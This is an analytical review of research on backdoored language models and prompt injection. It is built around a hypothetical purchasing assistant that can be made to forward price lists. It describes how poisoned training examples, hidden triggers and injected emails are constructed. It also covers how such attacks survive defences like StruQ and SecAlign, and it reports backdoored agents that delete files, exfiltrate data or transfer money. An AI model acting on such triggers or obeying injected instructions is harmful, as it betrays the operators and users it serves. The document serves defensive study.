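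With the hidden prompt, the Bible style worked on 31.5% of tickets for Phi-4 (a 14-billion-weight model), 89.5% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues attribute the rise to better comprehension, since this route requires the model to understand the rule. Fine-tuning was unreliable at first. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, five of the six styles worked at most 11% of the time, because the link made up so little of each training answer that the model hardly learned it. After the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded the link directly, the Shakespeare style's success rate rose from 11% to 94%.

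So neither route is stronger in general. The gap Yan and colleagues reported, between 11% and 44.5%, comes from one small model trained in one way. In more capable models, the written instruction may well be as effective as the stored one, which fits the idea that both attach a behavior to a trigger.

### What the defender can see

There is also a practical argument for treating the two as one threat, which doesn't depend on how models work inside. When the purchasing assistant is about to forward a file, the operator has only a prompt and a response, and doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. A defense that requires the operator to identify the kind of attack first is of little use at that moment.

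In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender uses a model through an online service and sees only the text and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor, whether its developer gave it a malicious system prompt, or how an injection might be worded. Pang and colleagues therefore group backdoors and prompt injections as "targeted attacks", which force the model to produce a particular sequence of tokens.

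They looked for a sign of this in the probabilities. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

e = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate. In ordinary writing, entropy jumps up and down from token to token. When a backdoor or an injection took over, it dropped close to zero and stayed there, usually below 0.01. That corresponds to giving a single token a probability of about 99.9%. Pang and colleagues call this an entropy lull. Lin and colleagues look for a different shared sign, an unusually large change in the output when their detector masks certain words.

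An entropy lull is most likely when the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed text, such as a web address. Yan and colleagues' poisoned model could criticize Biden in many different ways, so its answers would probably not show a lull. In the purchasing assistant, a command to send a file to a fixed address might show one, but so might a legitimate command, because tool calls have a rigid format.

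### Does a shared formula imply a shared cause?

Pang and colleagues themselves give two explanations for the lull. In a backdoor, training has made the attacker's text more probable after the trigger. In an injection, the model uses its ordinary ability to follow instructions and copies the text it was told to write. The lull looks the same in both cases, but an operator who deleted one poisoned email would fix only the injection.

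Lin and colleagues' joint formula is also looser than it looks. It lets the attacker choose both θ and t, which nobody carrying out a prompt injection can do. Taken alone, it doesn't describe a backdoor either, because a model that produced yᵗ in response to every prompt, with or without the trigger, would minimize the sum. Only the separate term for clean prompts rules this out. The definition has a similar gap. It also covers a user who adds "answer in French" to a prompt, since those words change the output in the intended direction and masking them changes it back. Whether t is an attack depends on whose intention it serves, which the formula doesn't represent.

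The mathematics behind the masking test also needs an extra assumption. Lin and colleagues prove that the attacker's output is less probable, by at least some margin, when part of the trigger is masked than when the same number of other words are masked. But the proof assumes that masking the trigger moves the model's outputs far enough in the relevant direction, and they note that optimizing an attack does not ensure this. Experiments are needed to show whether the assumption holds for real attacks.

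A defender of the one-threat view could reply that the difference between weights and context is itself less deep than it seems. *Learning without training* (2025) showed for a simple transformer block, one of the layers that make up a language model, that the effect of a context is the same as that of a small change to the weights. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to several current designs. The central step is short. Let W be a weight matrix, z the vector it would receive without the context, and z_C the vector it receives with the context. Change the weights by

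ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Multiplying the new matrix by z then gives Wz + W(z_C − z) = Wz_C, because zᵀz equals ‖z‖². Without the context, the new weights therefore produce exactly the output that the old weights produced with it. A further adjustment handles the rest of the block, and repeating the procedure layer by layer covers the whole model. Goldwaser and colleagues tried it on a Gemma 3 model with a prompt asking for a Martian weather forecast by a slightly annoyed robot. With patched weights and no prompt, the model gave almost the same next-token probabilities as it had with the original weights and the prompt.

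By this result, an injected instruction acts like a temporary change to the weights. However, ΔW contains both z and z_C, so calculating it requires running the model with the context, and every token needs a new patch. A backdoor, by contrast, is one set of weights that works on any input with the trigger. The equivalence also holds for every harmless prompt, so it can't explain what attacks in particular have in common.

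Evidence from inside the model would be a better reply. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied three model families and found internal features that many different backdoors share. Suppressing these features made the attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the attackers' behavior on clean prompts, which is good evidence that the features are a cause of that behavior. But the attacks came from fine-tuning or direct editing of the weights. To establish one cause for both threats, the same features would also have to drive the model's response to injected instructions.

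### When the trigger is an ordinary topic

The expression x ⊕ t assumes that something is added to a clean prompt, but Yan and colleagues' attack adds nothing to the prompt. When a user asks about Biden's health care plan, the subject of the question sets off the backdoor. Masking those words stops the negative answer but also removes the task, so there is no normal response to return to. Yan and colleagues note this difference from most backdoors and say that, strictly speaking, their attack belongs to "targeted poisoning attacks".

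Other triggers cause the same difficulty. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by a combination of one to five technical terms, in any order, chosen because they occur together in normal requests. In Wei and colleagues' attack, the trigger is the style of a passage, which can't be found in any single word. *SpecGuard* (2026) notes that even the length of an input can be a trigger.

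Topics can also be effective triggers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reused the data on Biden, OpenAI and abortion to compare topic triggers with specific trigger words. Another model scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.13 before any attack, about 0.2 with trigger words, and between 0.37 and 0.48 with Yan and colleagues' topic attack. Das and colleagues suggest that learning a topic may change the model more broadly than learning a word. But GPT-4 wrote the training answers for Yan and colleagues' attack. Two other topic attacks, trained on the smaller model's own answers, scored only 0.21 to 0.29, so a good part of the advantage may again come from the teacher.

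One reply is that such triggers make backdoors more like prompt injections, since both then work through meaning. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was a request to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". The model gave harmful answers 17.5% of the time with that wording and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", which was not in its training data. A prompt injection can likewise still work after it is reworded. This makes the two attacks more alike, but it also leaves defenders without a fixed text to look for.

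People who hold this view could also replace the trigger instead of removing it. Yan and colleagues tested their model on similar requests about other subjects, and the negative tone largely disappeared. This kind of comparison shows that a topic matters while keeping the prompt complete. But the defender still has to guess which topic to vary and know how much honest answers would differ, since a fair account of one politician may be more critical than a fair account of another.

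Proponents of the one-threat view could also claim less. Lin and colleagues say their method is not designed for attacks that rewrite the whole prompt in another style. If the one-threat view covers only triggers that can be removed without disrupting the user's task, it includes the reference code in version A and the instruction in version B, but leaves out a backdoor that forwards files whenever a supplier mentions a certain metal. Masking the metal's name would stop the forwarding, but the purchasing department would get a summary that didn't say what the supplier was selling.

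## The case for two threats: weights and context need different remedies

A developer who discovers a backdoor can stop using the model, and an operator who discovers an injected instruction can delete the email that contains it. Neither step would fix the other problem. Researchers and engineers who treat the two threats as separate start from this difference. They can accept that a reference code and an instruction are both inputs that trigger the attacker's behavior, and still say that a defender needs to know where the cause is and who can remove it.

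### Four combinations

The weights can be clean or poisoned, and the text in the context can be ordinary or altered by an attacker:

| | Ordinary text | Text altered by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | The assistant works normally | Prompt injection, as in version B. Deleting the email stops it. Another clean model may well obey the same email |
| Poisoned weights | A backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally, such as the name of a metal. Replacing the model stops it. There is no planted text to delete | Version A, when the attacker emails the reference code. Replacing the model stops it. Deleting the email stops it only until the code arrives again |

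The attacker in version B can send a second email, so deleting the first stops only that attack. But the operator at least has something to delete. If a model's weights are poisoned so that it misbehaves on ordinary text, even a perfect filter on incoming email would find nothing, because every email is legitimate. Fendley and colleagues' term "identity trigger" describes this case.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built backdoors into agents that use tools. Each agent's system prompt included the user's location and IP address. One poisoned agent transferred money when the address fell within a certain range. Other triggers were a city, the language of the user's request, and a formal, bureaucratic writing style. A user in the trigger city could therefore set off the backdoor with an ordinary request.

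A backdoor is also hard to correct through the context. Yan and colleagues added a request to every prompt for their poisoned model to answer accurately and avoid bias, but this had almost no effect on the slanted answers. The request worked better on a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the share of negative answers about Joe Biden fell from 29% to 12%, but a clean model gave negative answers only 0.5% of the time. More capable models might respond better still, but someone would first have to know what to ask for, since a request to avoid bias would not stop an assistant from forwarding a price list.

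### Keeping poisoned examples out

The first chance to stop a backdoor comes before training, when the developer can record where each example came from and confirm that nobody has changed the file since the supplier delivered it. If a supplier later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can drop that supplier's examples and train again. These provenance checks help against attackers who publish a poisoned dataset or take a job labeling data. But they don't show whether the examples are good. An attacker may have infiltrated an honest contractor, and a web page often has no supplier to hold responsible.

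The developer can also filter the examples by their content. Yan and colleagues tested a quality filter on their poisoned data. They expected it to work because their attack removes the virtual prompt from each example, which leaves an answer that doesn't quite match the request. They had ChatGPT rate every example and kept only those above a threshold, which cut the dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. Of the 520 poisoned examples in each dataset, roughly these numbers remained, calculated from the shares they report:

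| Attacker's aim | Poisoned examples left | Share of the filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 0.03% |
| Extra line in Python code | 6 | 0.07% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 14 | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 106 | 1.14% |

In the first four cases, the attack's effect fell to about the level of a clean model. In the other three, it weakened but did not disappear. For positive answers about Biden, the filter kept about 20% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share rose from its original 1%. The filter did no better than discarding examples at random, probably because a favorable answer about a politician looks like a good answer. The clean model was already positive about Biden 82.5% of the time.

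A filter also has to be very thorough. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests, only 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative responses about Biden from 0% to 26%. In version A, the poisoned examples contain a command to forward a file that nobody asked for, which should be easier to catch than a change of tone. But an attacker who knows about the filter can write examples that look less suspicious. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass automated screening and still make a small model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions.

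### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test a new supplier's data by training a small model on it alone and looking for odd behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can miss a backdoor, because some poisoned data has an effect only after the developer mixes it with clean data.

In their main experiment, the researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists. (Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait, provided both started from the same weights.) The copy never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 number lists that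 the original model had written for users with other names or none, and trained a new copy on them all, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and never did so for other names.

More training was not the cause, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. The effect also appeared without a German-speaking teacher. In one test, 600 examples paired the name Michael with bird names that had gone out of use since 1838. Adding 20,000 examples that paired other names with bird names still in use raised the share of the model's answers to Michael that sounded nineteenth-century from 8.1% to 71.9%.

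Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, since it makes up most of each example. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. Clean lists without Michael and without the trait rule out the task as the explanation and leave the name. The fraction of the trait that appears when someone mentions Michael is

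T = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists crediting the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, T is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and T rises to 0.76. With 100,000 unrelated examples, q is 0 and T stays at 0.03. The formula reproduces the shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma 3, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

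Yan and colleagues had found that clean data could weaken a backdoor. They kept the poisoned examples about Biden at 0.5% of the data and added more and more examples with normal answers about him, and the share of negative answers about him fell from 44.5% to 13%. The two results are compatible because Yan and colleagues' clean examples contained the trigger and contradicted the poison, while Clarke and colleagues' lacked the trigger and made it stand out. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose between these kinds of data, and an ordinary mixture will mostly lack the trigger.

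Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they made themselves, and they did not test pretraining. Their result is therefore a warning about a weakness in one method of auditing, and there is no evidence yet that attackers exploit it. A developer could respond by testing the full mixture as well as each supplier's part. The researchers also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's own template, before combining the data. They haven't tested this as a defense, but when they deleted the names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment, the effect vanished every time.

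### Reconstructing the trigger

If poisoned data gets through, the developer can look for the trigger in the finished model. Older methods use the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output, to search for a string that produces the bad behavior. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) consider these methods imprecise on language models except in simple cases, and instead train the poisoned model to name its own trigger.

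Their method assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do but not what sets it off. In one test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests whenever the word "SUDO" appeared. The researchers first trained the model on its tuning data in reverse, so that it learned to guess a prompt from a response. This step alone hardly helped. Then they repeated the following cycle:

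1. They gave the model a harmful request, told it that it might have a backdoor, and asked it to propose a trigger.
2. They attached the proposed trigger to ten harmful requests and sent them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model.
3. Another model judged how many of the ten responses were harmful.
4. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring proposals more likely in the next round.

The score combines a candidate's success rate, S, with a reward for being short, K:

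R = (S + S × K) / 2

K is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at twenty tokens, and then drops quickly towards 0. A one-token candidate that works on eight of the ten requests scores 0.8, while a twenty-token candidate with the same success rate scores about 0.6. A short candidate that never works scores 0, because K is always multiplied by S. Useful candidates are rare at first, so the researchers also stored the best ones and fed them back into later rounds.

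Early in training, the model proposed phrases from the request, such as "fake weight loss drug". Later it proposed a longer string that included "SUDO", and finally "SUDO" alone. Across five backdoors, the overlap between the proposed and true triggers rose from almost 0 to between 0.54 and 1 (an exact match). The lowest score was for a backdoor triggered by ten copies of an unusual character. The model proposed five, which also activated it.

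A developer can use the recovered trigger in two ways. One is to retrain the model on harmful requests that contain the trigger, paired with safe answers. This reduced the success rate of the "SUDO" backdoor from 79.4% to 4.7%. The other is to have a separate model block any input that contains the trigger or something similar, without changing the original model. This filter's accuracy averaged 95.6% across the five backdoors.

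To use the method on version A, the developer would have to suspect that the backdoor forwards files, because the method needs a way to score success. The reversal step also needs the original tuning data, which a manufacturer that downloaded the finished model would not have. The length reward suits a reference code much better than a style of writing as a trigger, because a style can't be reduced to a short string.

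If the same search were run on a clean purchasing assistant, with no planted trigger to find, it would probably produce a plain instruction to forward the file, because that often works on clean weights. A developer can safely remove a model's response to a meaningless code. But training the assistant to ignore the forwarding instruction wherever it appeared would also stop it from obeying a manager with a legitimate reason to send a file, so its response has to depend on who gave the instruction.

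### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A backdoor can survive further training on clean data, a property that Fendley and colleagues call persistence. Huang and colleagues tested another remedy on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

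The original backdoors worked almost every time their triggers were present and never without them. Their actions included deleting files, emailing data to an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first backdoor survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. When both triggers were the same type, such as two cities, the original action never survived intact. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger's type can't rely on this, but could try planting triggers of several types.

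The second step removed most of what was left. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of it. In one, they trained the agent to carry on with the user's task as if the known trigger weren't there. This reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, but the share of normal tasks the agent completed fell by about four percentage points. In the other, the agent announced that it had noticed the trigger and then declined to act on it, which worked in 14 of 18 runs. The announcement persisted, so a model can continue to recognize a trigger after it has stopped doing what the attacker wanted.

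An attacker could respond by planting more backdoors. In models with two to four backdoors, the first step erased only 36% of the backdoors. After both steps, the original backdoors had a success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 measurements. In a separate test, the defender knew one trigger and trained against it directly, which also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases.

These are good results for a defender who starts without knowing the trigger, but they come from one fairly small model and one simulated environment. The backdoors were also ordinary, whereas Huang and colleagues cite other work in which attackers designed backdoors to survive further training. For a purchasing assistant with access to the company's files, a remedy that fails in one run out of 22 may be acceptable only alongside other protection, particularly since the defender can't easily tell which run failed.

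Another option is to mix in clean weights. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier method, Fine-mixing, in which the developer combines the suspect model's weights with those of a copy saved before the suspicious tuning, then tunes the mixture on trusted data. This dilutes whatever the poisoned tuning added, but also some of what the legitimate tuning taught. The method requires a clean earlier copy, which doesn't exist if the poison entered during pretraining.

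All of these remedies target an association that the attacker added and the model doesn't need. Prompt injection leaves them no such association to target, because it exploits the ability that makes the assistant useful.

### Marking data as data

To stop injections in general, a developer has to teach the model to follow instructions only if they come from the right place. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) does this in two steps, inspired by the fix for SQL injection. In the first step, ordinary software puts the user's instruction and the outside data into separate sections, with special tokens reserved for the boundaries. The software also deletes any text in the data that could produce those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because cutting one marker out of the middle of another can leave a complete marker behind.

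This prevents an email from forging a boundary, but it doesn't make the model respect the real one, so the second step is instruction-priority training. Half of the training examples are normal. In the other half, wherever an example has a data section, the researchers add an instruction from another example to the end of that section. Sometimes they first insert a false answer to the user's request, so that the task looks finished. The correct output is always the answer to the user's instruction.

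For the purchasing assistant, an example might ask for a summary of an email about delivery dates, with the question "Which planet is the largest?" added at the end of the email. Let x be this whole input and y⁺ the summary. StruQ minimizes

L = −log p(y⁺ | x)

The loss falls as the model gives the summary a higher probability, but the formula does not include "Jupiter", the answer to the injected question. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a weakness. A model that sorts emails into two categories can only make one category more probable by making the other less probable. But a language model can produce an enormous number of different texts, and any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so training can make the summary more probable without making the answer to the injected question much less probable.

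SecAlign adds that answer, y⁻, to each training example. It uses direct preference optimization, a method originally developed to train models on people's preferences between answers:

r(y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy made before this training. The quantity r(y) measures how much more or less probable answer y has become, and β, set to 0.1, scales the difference. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

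At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both r values are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the probability of the summary unchanged but lowers the log-probability of "Jupiter" by 30. The difference between the r values is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the loss falls to about 0.05. StruQ's loss would not change. In an experiment on a 7-billion-weight Llama model, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the answers to injected instructions to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

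Both methods build their training data from existing tuning examples, which supply the instruction, the data, the right answer and the wrong answer. Nobody has to write a malicious instruction or label anything by hand. A model can learn from StruQ's pairs to answer the instruction in the trusted section even when another one follows. SecAlign's triples also show it which answer to avoid. The added instructions are harmless, so the model can't learn to recognize malicious content from either dataset, and only the position of the instruction determines which answer is right.

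This is the right lesson for version B. It has little bearing on version A, where the email contains no instruction and the forwarding comes from an association in the weights. In SecAlign's training data, the answer the model should avoid is always a response to something written in the data section. No example shows a bare reference code followed by a command the model should avoid.

StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten injection attack to 2% or less on two 7-billion-weight models, although some had worked 96% of the time on the undefended models. It did worse against automated attacks. One that uses the model's gradients to choose extra text still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues then compared StruQ with SecAlign on two newer models. The strongest attack they tried succeeded 89% and 97% of the time without a defense,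 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. SecAlign did not measurably reduce the quality of normal answers.

Most of these tests counted an attack as successful if the model printed a certain word, which is very different from forwarding a file with a tool. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later reported attacks, designed around the models' architecture, that break defenses based on fine-tuning. Instruction-priority training thus makes injection harder but doesn't separate commands from data as firmly as database engines do.

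### How much the difference in remedies proves

Training-data poisoning and prompt injection need different repairs, which is a strong reason to treat them as separate threats. Auditing the tuning data would not make the purchasing assistant less likely to obey an injected email, and deleting a suspicious email would not remove a backdoor from the weights. A manufacturer that buys protection against one threat therefore has no good reason to expect protection against the other.

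But a remedy can act somewhere other than where the attack entered. StruQ and SecAlign change the model's weights to defend against attacks that arrive through the context, while Shen and colleagues' filter screens the context for a trigger whose effect is stored in the weights.

The argument also concerns what to do once the operator knows the cause. Before then, a detector could raise the alarm in either case, and a rule against sending files to unknown addresses could stop both attacks. But the operator would still need to find out whether to delete an email or replace the model, because a backdoor left in place could later cause harm that the rule doesn't cover.

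The table is also weak in the corner where both the weights and the text are under attack, because it treats the two attacks as independent. An attacker can poison a model specifically to make it obey injected instructions. Chen and colleagues (not the Chen behind StruQ and SecAlign) found that both defenses failed on such a model when its trigger was present. A developer who tests for injections only on clean weights would miss this failure.

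## The case for joint testing: attacks that need both poisoned data and injected text

An attacker who can reach both the tuning data and the inbox can combine versions A and B. In version C, the contractor's examples train the purchasing assistant to obey any instruction that appears between two copies of a certain reference code. Months later, a supplier's email arrives with the code, an instruction to forward the price list, and the code again. The poisoned assistant forwards the list, whereas a clean model trained to ignore instructions in emails would probably just write the summary.

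This is a two-stage attack, meaning that it needs both poisoned training data and attacker text in the context. Version A also fits this definition when the attacker emails the code, although the emailed text contains no instruction. People who argue for joint testing can accept that the two threats need different remedies, but they worry that a remedy tested against one threat may fail when an attacker combines them. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that attackers who coordinate across stages can evade isolated defenses.

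Suppose poisoned examples have a 10% chance of getting past the developer's audit, and the assistant's training against injections stops all but 0.4% of them. If these failures were independent, both would happen 0.04% of the time. But Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training let about 98% of injections through when the model was poisoned and the trigger was present. That makes the joint figure 9.8%, or 245 times as high. The failures are linked because the defense and the poisoning both change the model's weights. A filter that runs as separate software in front of the model does not have this weakness.

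### Poison that makes every injection work better

PoisonedAlign, the attack by Shao and colleagues, makes a model more likely to follow injected instructions in general, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a code in advance. To build a poisoned example, the attacker takes two ordinary questions with good answers, joins the questions with a separator, and marks the second answer as better than the first. For the purchasing assistant, the prompt might be a request to summarize an email, then a false statement that the task is complete, then "Which planet is the largest?" The preferred answer would be "Jupiter" and the rejected answer would be the summary.

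Such an example contains nothing harmful. SecAlign, the defense described earlier, uses training examples in nearly the same form, but with the preference reversed. The same training method can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's resistance to injection, depending on who supplies the labels.

Shao and colleagues tuned four open models on 1,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and ORCA-DPO, with and without 100 poisoned examples. They then attacked the models with the Combined Attack. The table gives the hard success value (ASV-hard).

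| Model | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | ORCA-DPO, clean | ORCA-DPO, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The poison barely changed Llama 3's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 63.4% to 63.6%, and its score on a set of math word problems went from 76.6% to 75.3%. The attack also worked on GPT-4o mini, which the researchers tuned through Microsoft's public service using only the preferred answers. For that model, the hard value rose from 0.52 to 0.69 on ORCA-DPO.

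Llama 3 and Gemma were the most affected, and Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because these models were already better at following instructions. Four models are too few to establish that, but if it is right, the attack would not become less effective as models improve.

Some of the increase arises because the hard value counts an attack as successful only if the user's task goes unanswered. In one pair of tasks, the user's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the injected task was to classify a text as positive or negative. On ORCA-DPO, the hard value for this pair rose from 0.03 to 0.91, but the soft value rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. The clean model was already doing the attacker's task almost every time, so poisoning mainly stopped it from answering the user as well. In other pairs, both values rose substantially. When the injected task was to correct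 grammar and the user's was to detect hate speech, the soft value rose from 0.30 to 0.83.

Shao and colleagues distinguish PoisonedAlign from a conventional backdoor, which ties a fixed behavior to a particular word or phrase. Their poisoned model responds to a pattern, a separator followed by a new instruction, and does whatever that instruction asks. An attacker can write this pattern in countless ways. They made the poisoned examples with the Combined Attack's separator, but the model also became more vulnerable to the other four separators, including the empty one.

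The PoisonedAlign paper also compared its attack with real backdoors, using Llama 3 and HH-RLHF. The backdoor training prompts contained a trigger but no injected question. With a trigger word, the hard value fell by 0.01, and with the Combined Attack's separator as the trigger, it rose by 0.11. PoisonedAlign raised it by 0.27. Most of the effect thus depends on training examples that contain a second instruction and reward the model for switching to it.

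This attack also fits the formal definition of a backdoor if the trigger set is every prompt that contains a second instruction. But a clean model already gives the attacker's response to many of those prompts, so there is no sharp line between normal and triggered behavior.

The lack of a secret trigger also makes the attack easier to notice. A developer who ran a standard injection test on the finished model would get a hard value of 0.70, and could compare it with the 0.37 of a model tuned on trusted data. SecAlign might repair the damage, since it trains the opposite preference on similar prompts, but this is a guess because Shao and colleagues tested two backdoor detectors, BEAT and BAIT, and no defense made for prompt injection. PoisonedAlign does show that testing a model once for injections is not enough if developers then continue to tune it on outside data.

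### A code that marks instructions to obey

Version C is harder to catch because the model passes the injection test as long as the code is absent. Chen and colleagues built such a backdoor. Each of their poisoned examples contains an ordinary instruction, the trigger, a second ordinary instruction, the trigger again, and a repeat of the first instruction. The answer responds only to the instruction between the triggers. Repeating the first instruction at the end trains the model to follow the enclosed one regardless of what comes after it, and makes the example look less unusual to filters that search for improbable text.

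They tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and then trained the models further with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 examples. In the phishing test, the user asked a question about a retrieved document, and an instruction in the document told the model to output only a certain web address. The attack counted as a success if the address appeared in the answer. The table gives success rates over 500 tests, in percent.

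| Model | Injected text | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Combined Attack | 100 | 25.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Instruction between triggers | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Combined Attack | 52.6 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction between triggers | 100 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Combined Attack | 100 | 39.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction between triggers | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |

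SecAlign kept the success rate of all five kinds of ordinary injection at 0.4% or less. Simpler defenses, such as repeating the user's instruction after the document or warning the model about attacks, did not reduce the success rate of the triggered instructions.

The backdoor also worked for instructions that didn't involve web addresses. Although the poisoned examples contained only harmless instructions, the models followed triggered instructions to answer an unrelated question at least 90% of the time after SecAlign. An attacker can therefore choose the instruction long after the poisoning, whereas in a plain backdoor like version A, the attacker has to decide before training what the model will do.

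The models did not always obey the trigger. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and an order never to reveal it. Triggered instructions extracted the password in 59% to 63% of attempts after SecAlign, but ordinary injections already succeeded in 51% to 56% of attempts on Mistral, so the trigger added little for that model. In a single example requesting an insult, the Qwen model complied and the Llama model refused. Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training survived the backdoor.

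Another exception occurred when the injected instruction asked for an advertisement. SecAlign reduced the success rate on Mistral to 50%, while the rate stayed at 100% for every other combination of model and defense. Chen and colleagues suggest that SecAlign's training examples may have included instructions resembling requests for advertisements.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered. On Qwen2, 500 examples worked about as well as 2,000. With 100, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time without a defense and about 7% with StruQ. The backdoor became strong enough to survive StruQ somewhere between 100 and 500 examples. A data audit that removes most of the poison could therefore help a lot even if it misses some, because the model's training against injections might stop the weaker backdoor that remains.

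The triggered attack is also easy to notice. With no defense, the models answered the user's own question in fewer than 1% of triggered tests, compared with 11% to 21% under the Combined Attack. A purchasing assistant that forwarded the price list but returned no summary would soon attract attention. The attacker could avoid this by having the injected instruction request the summary too.

### Mixing in clean weights

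Chen and colleagues also tried fine-mixing, described earlier, with the original pretrained models as the clean copies. They kept the weights that differed least from the clean model's and replaced the rest before tuning the mixture. These are the success rates of triggered instructions afterwards, in percent:

| Model | Phishing | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6 | 90.6 |
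| Qwen2 7B | 71.0 | 92.4 |

Results vary so much between tasks that testing only one could be very misleading. A developer who checked the repaired Llama model only for phishing would conclude that the backdoor was gone, although half of the triggered requests for an advertisement still worked. Chen and colleagues report no test of SecAlign applied after fine-mixing. Each defense removes something the other leaves behind, so the combination could work better than either alone, at least on Llama.

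### A defense that never saw the trigger

The paper's title states that backdoor-powered attacks "nullify" defenses. One could object that the test was unfair, because SecAlign's training examples contain many injected instructions but none between the triggers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared a kind of attack included in SecAlign's training with one that was not. The result could have been very different if the developer had known the trigger, as Shen and colleagues' retraining against a recovered trigger suggests.

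On the other hand, a real developer wouldn't know the trigger. Instruction-priority training is also meant to teach a general rule that holds however the attacker words the email, and SecAlign did generalize to several kinds of separator. The experiment shows that a backdoor can create an exception to the rule and that training on ordinary injections doesn't remove it. This is probably because the examples don't contain the trigger, which is the reason Souly and colleagues give for clean data in general.

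The results show only that the defense failed when the developer applied it in its standard form to a model with a strong backdoor, which is a narrower conclusion than the title. A developer could modify the defense by adding random codes and phrases around the injected instructions in the training examples, to teach the model that no surrounding text gives an instruction authority. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but Huang and colleagues' success with planted triggers, described earlier, suggests that it might help even if none of the random codes matched the attacker's.

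A second problem with the comparison is that the 0.4% baseline overstates SecAlign's security, because all five ordinary injections were fixed, handwritten templates. According to *SecPO* (2026), newer attacks that adapt to the defense succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later model based on the same method. An attacker with the skill and access to run those attacks doesn't need to poison the training data. The backdoor would still appeal to an attacker who can't experiment on the model, because one short string works on almost every attempt.

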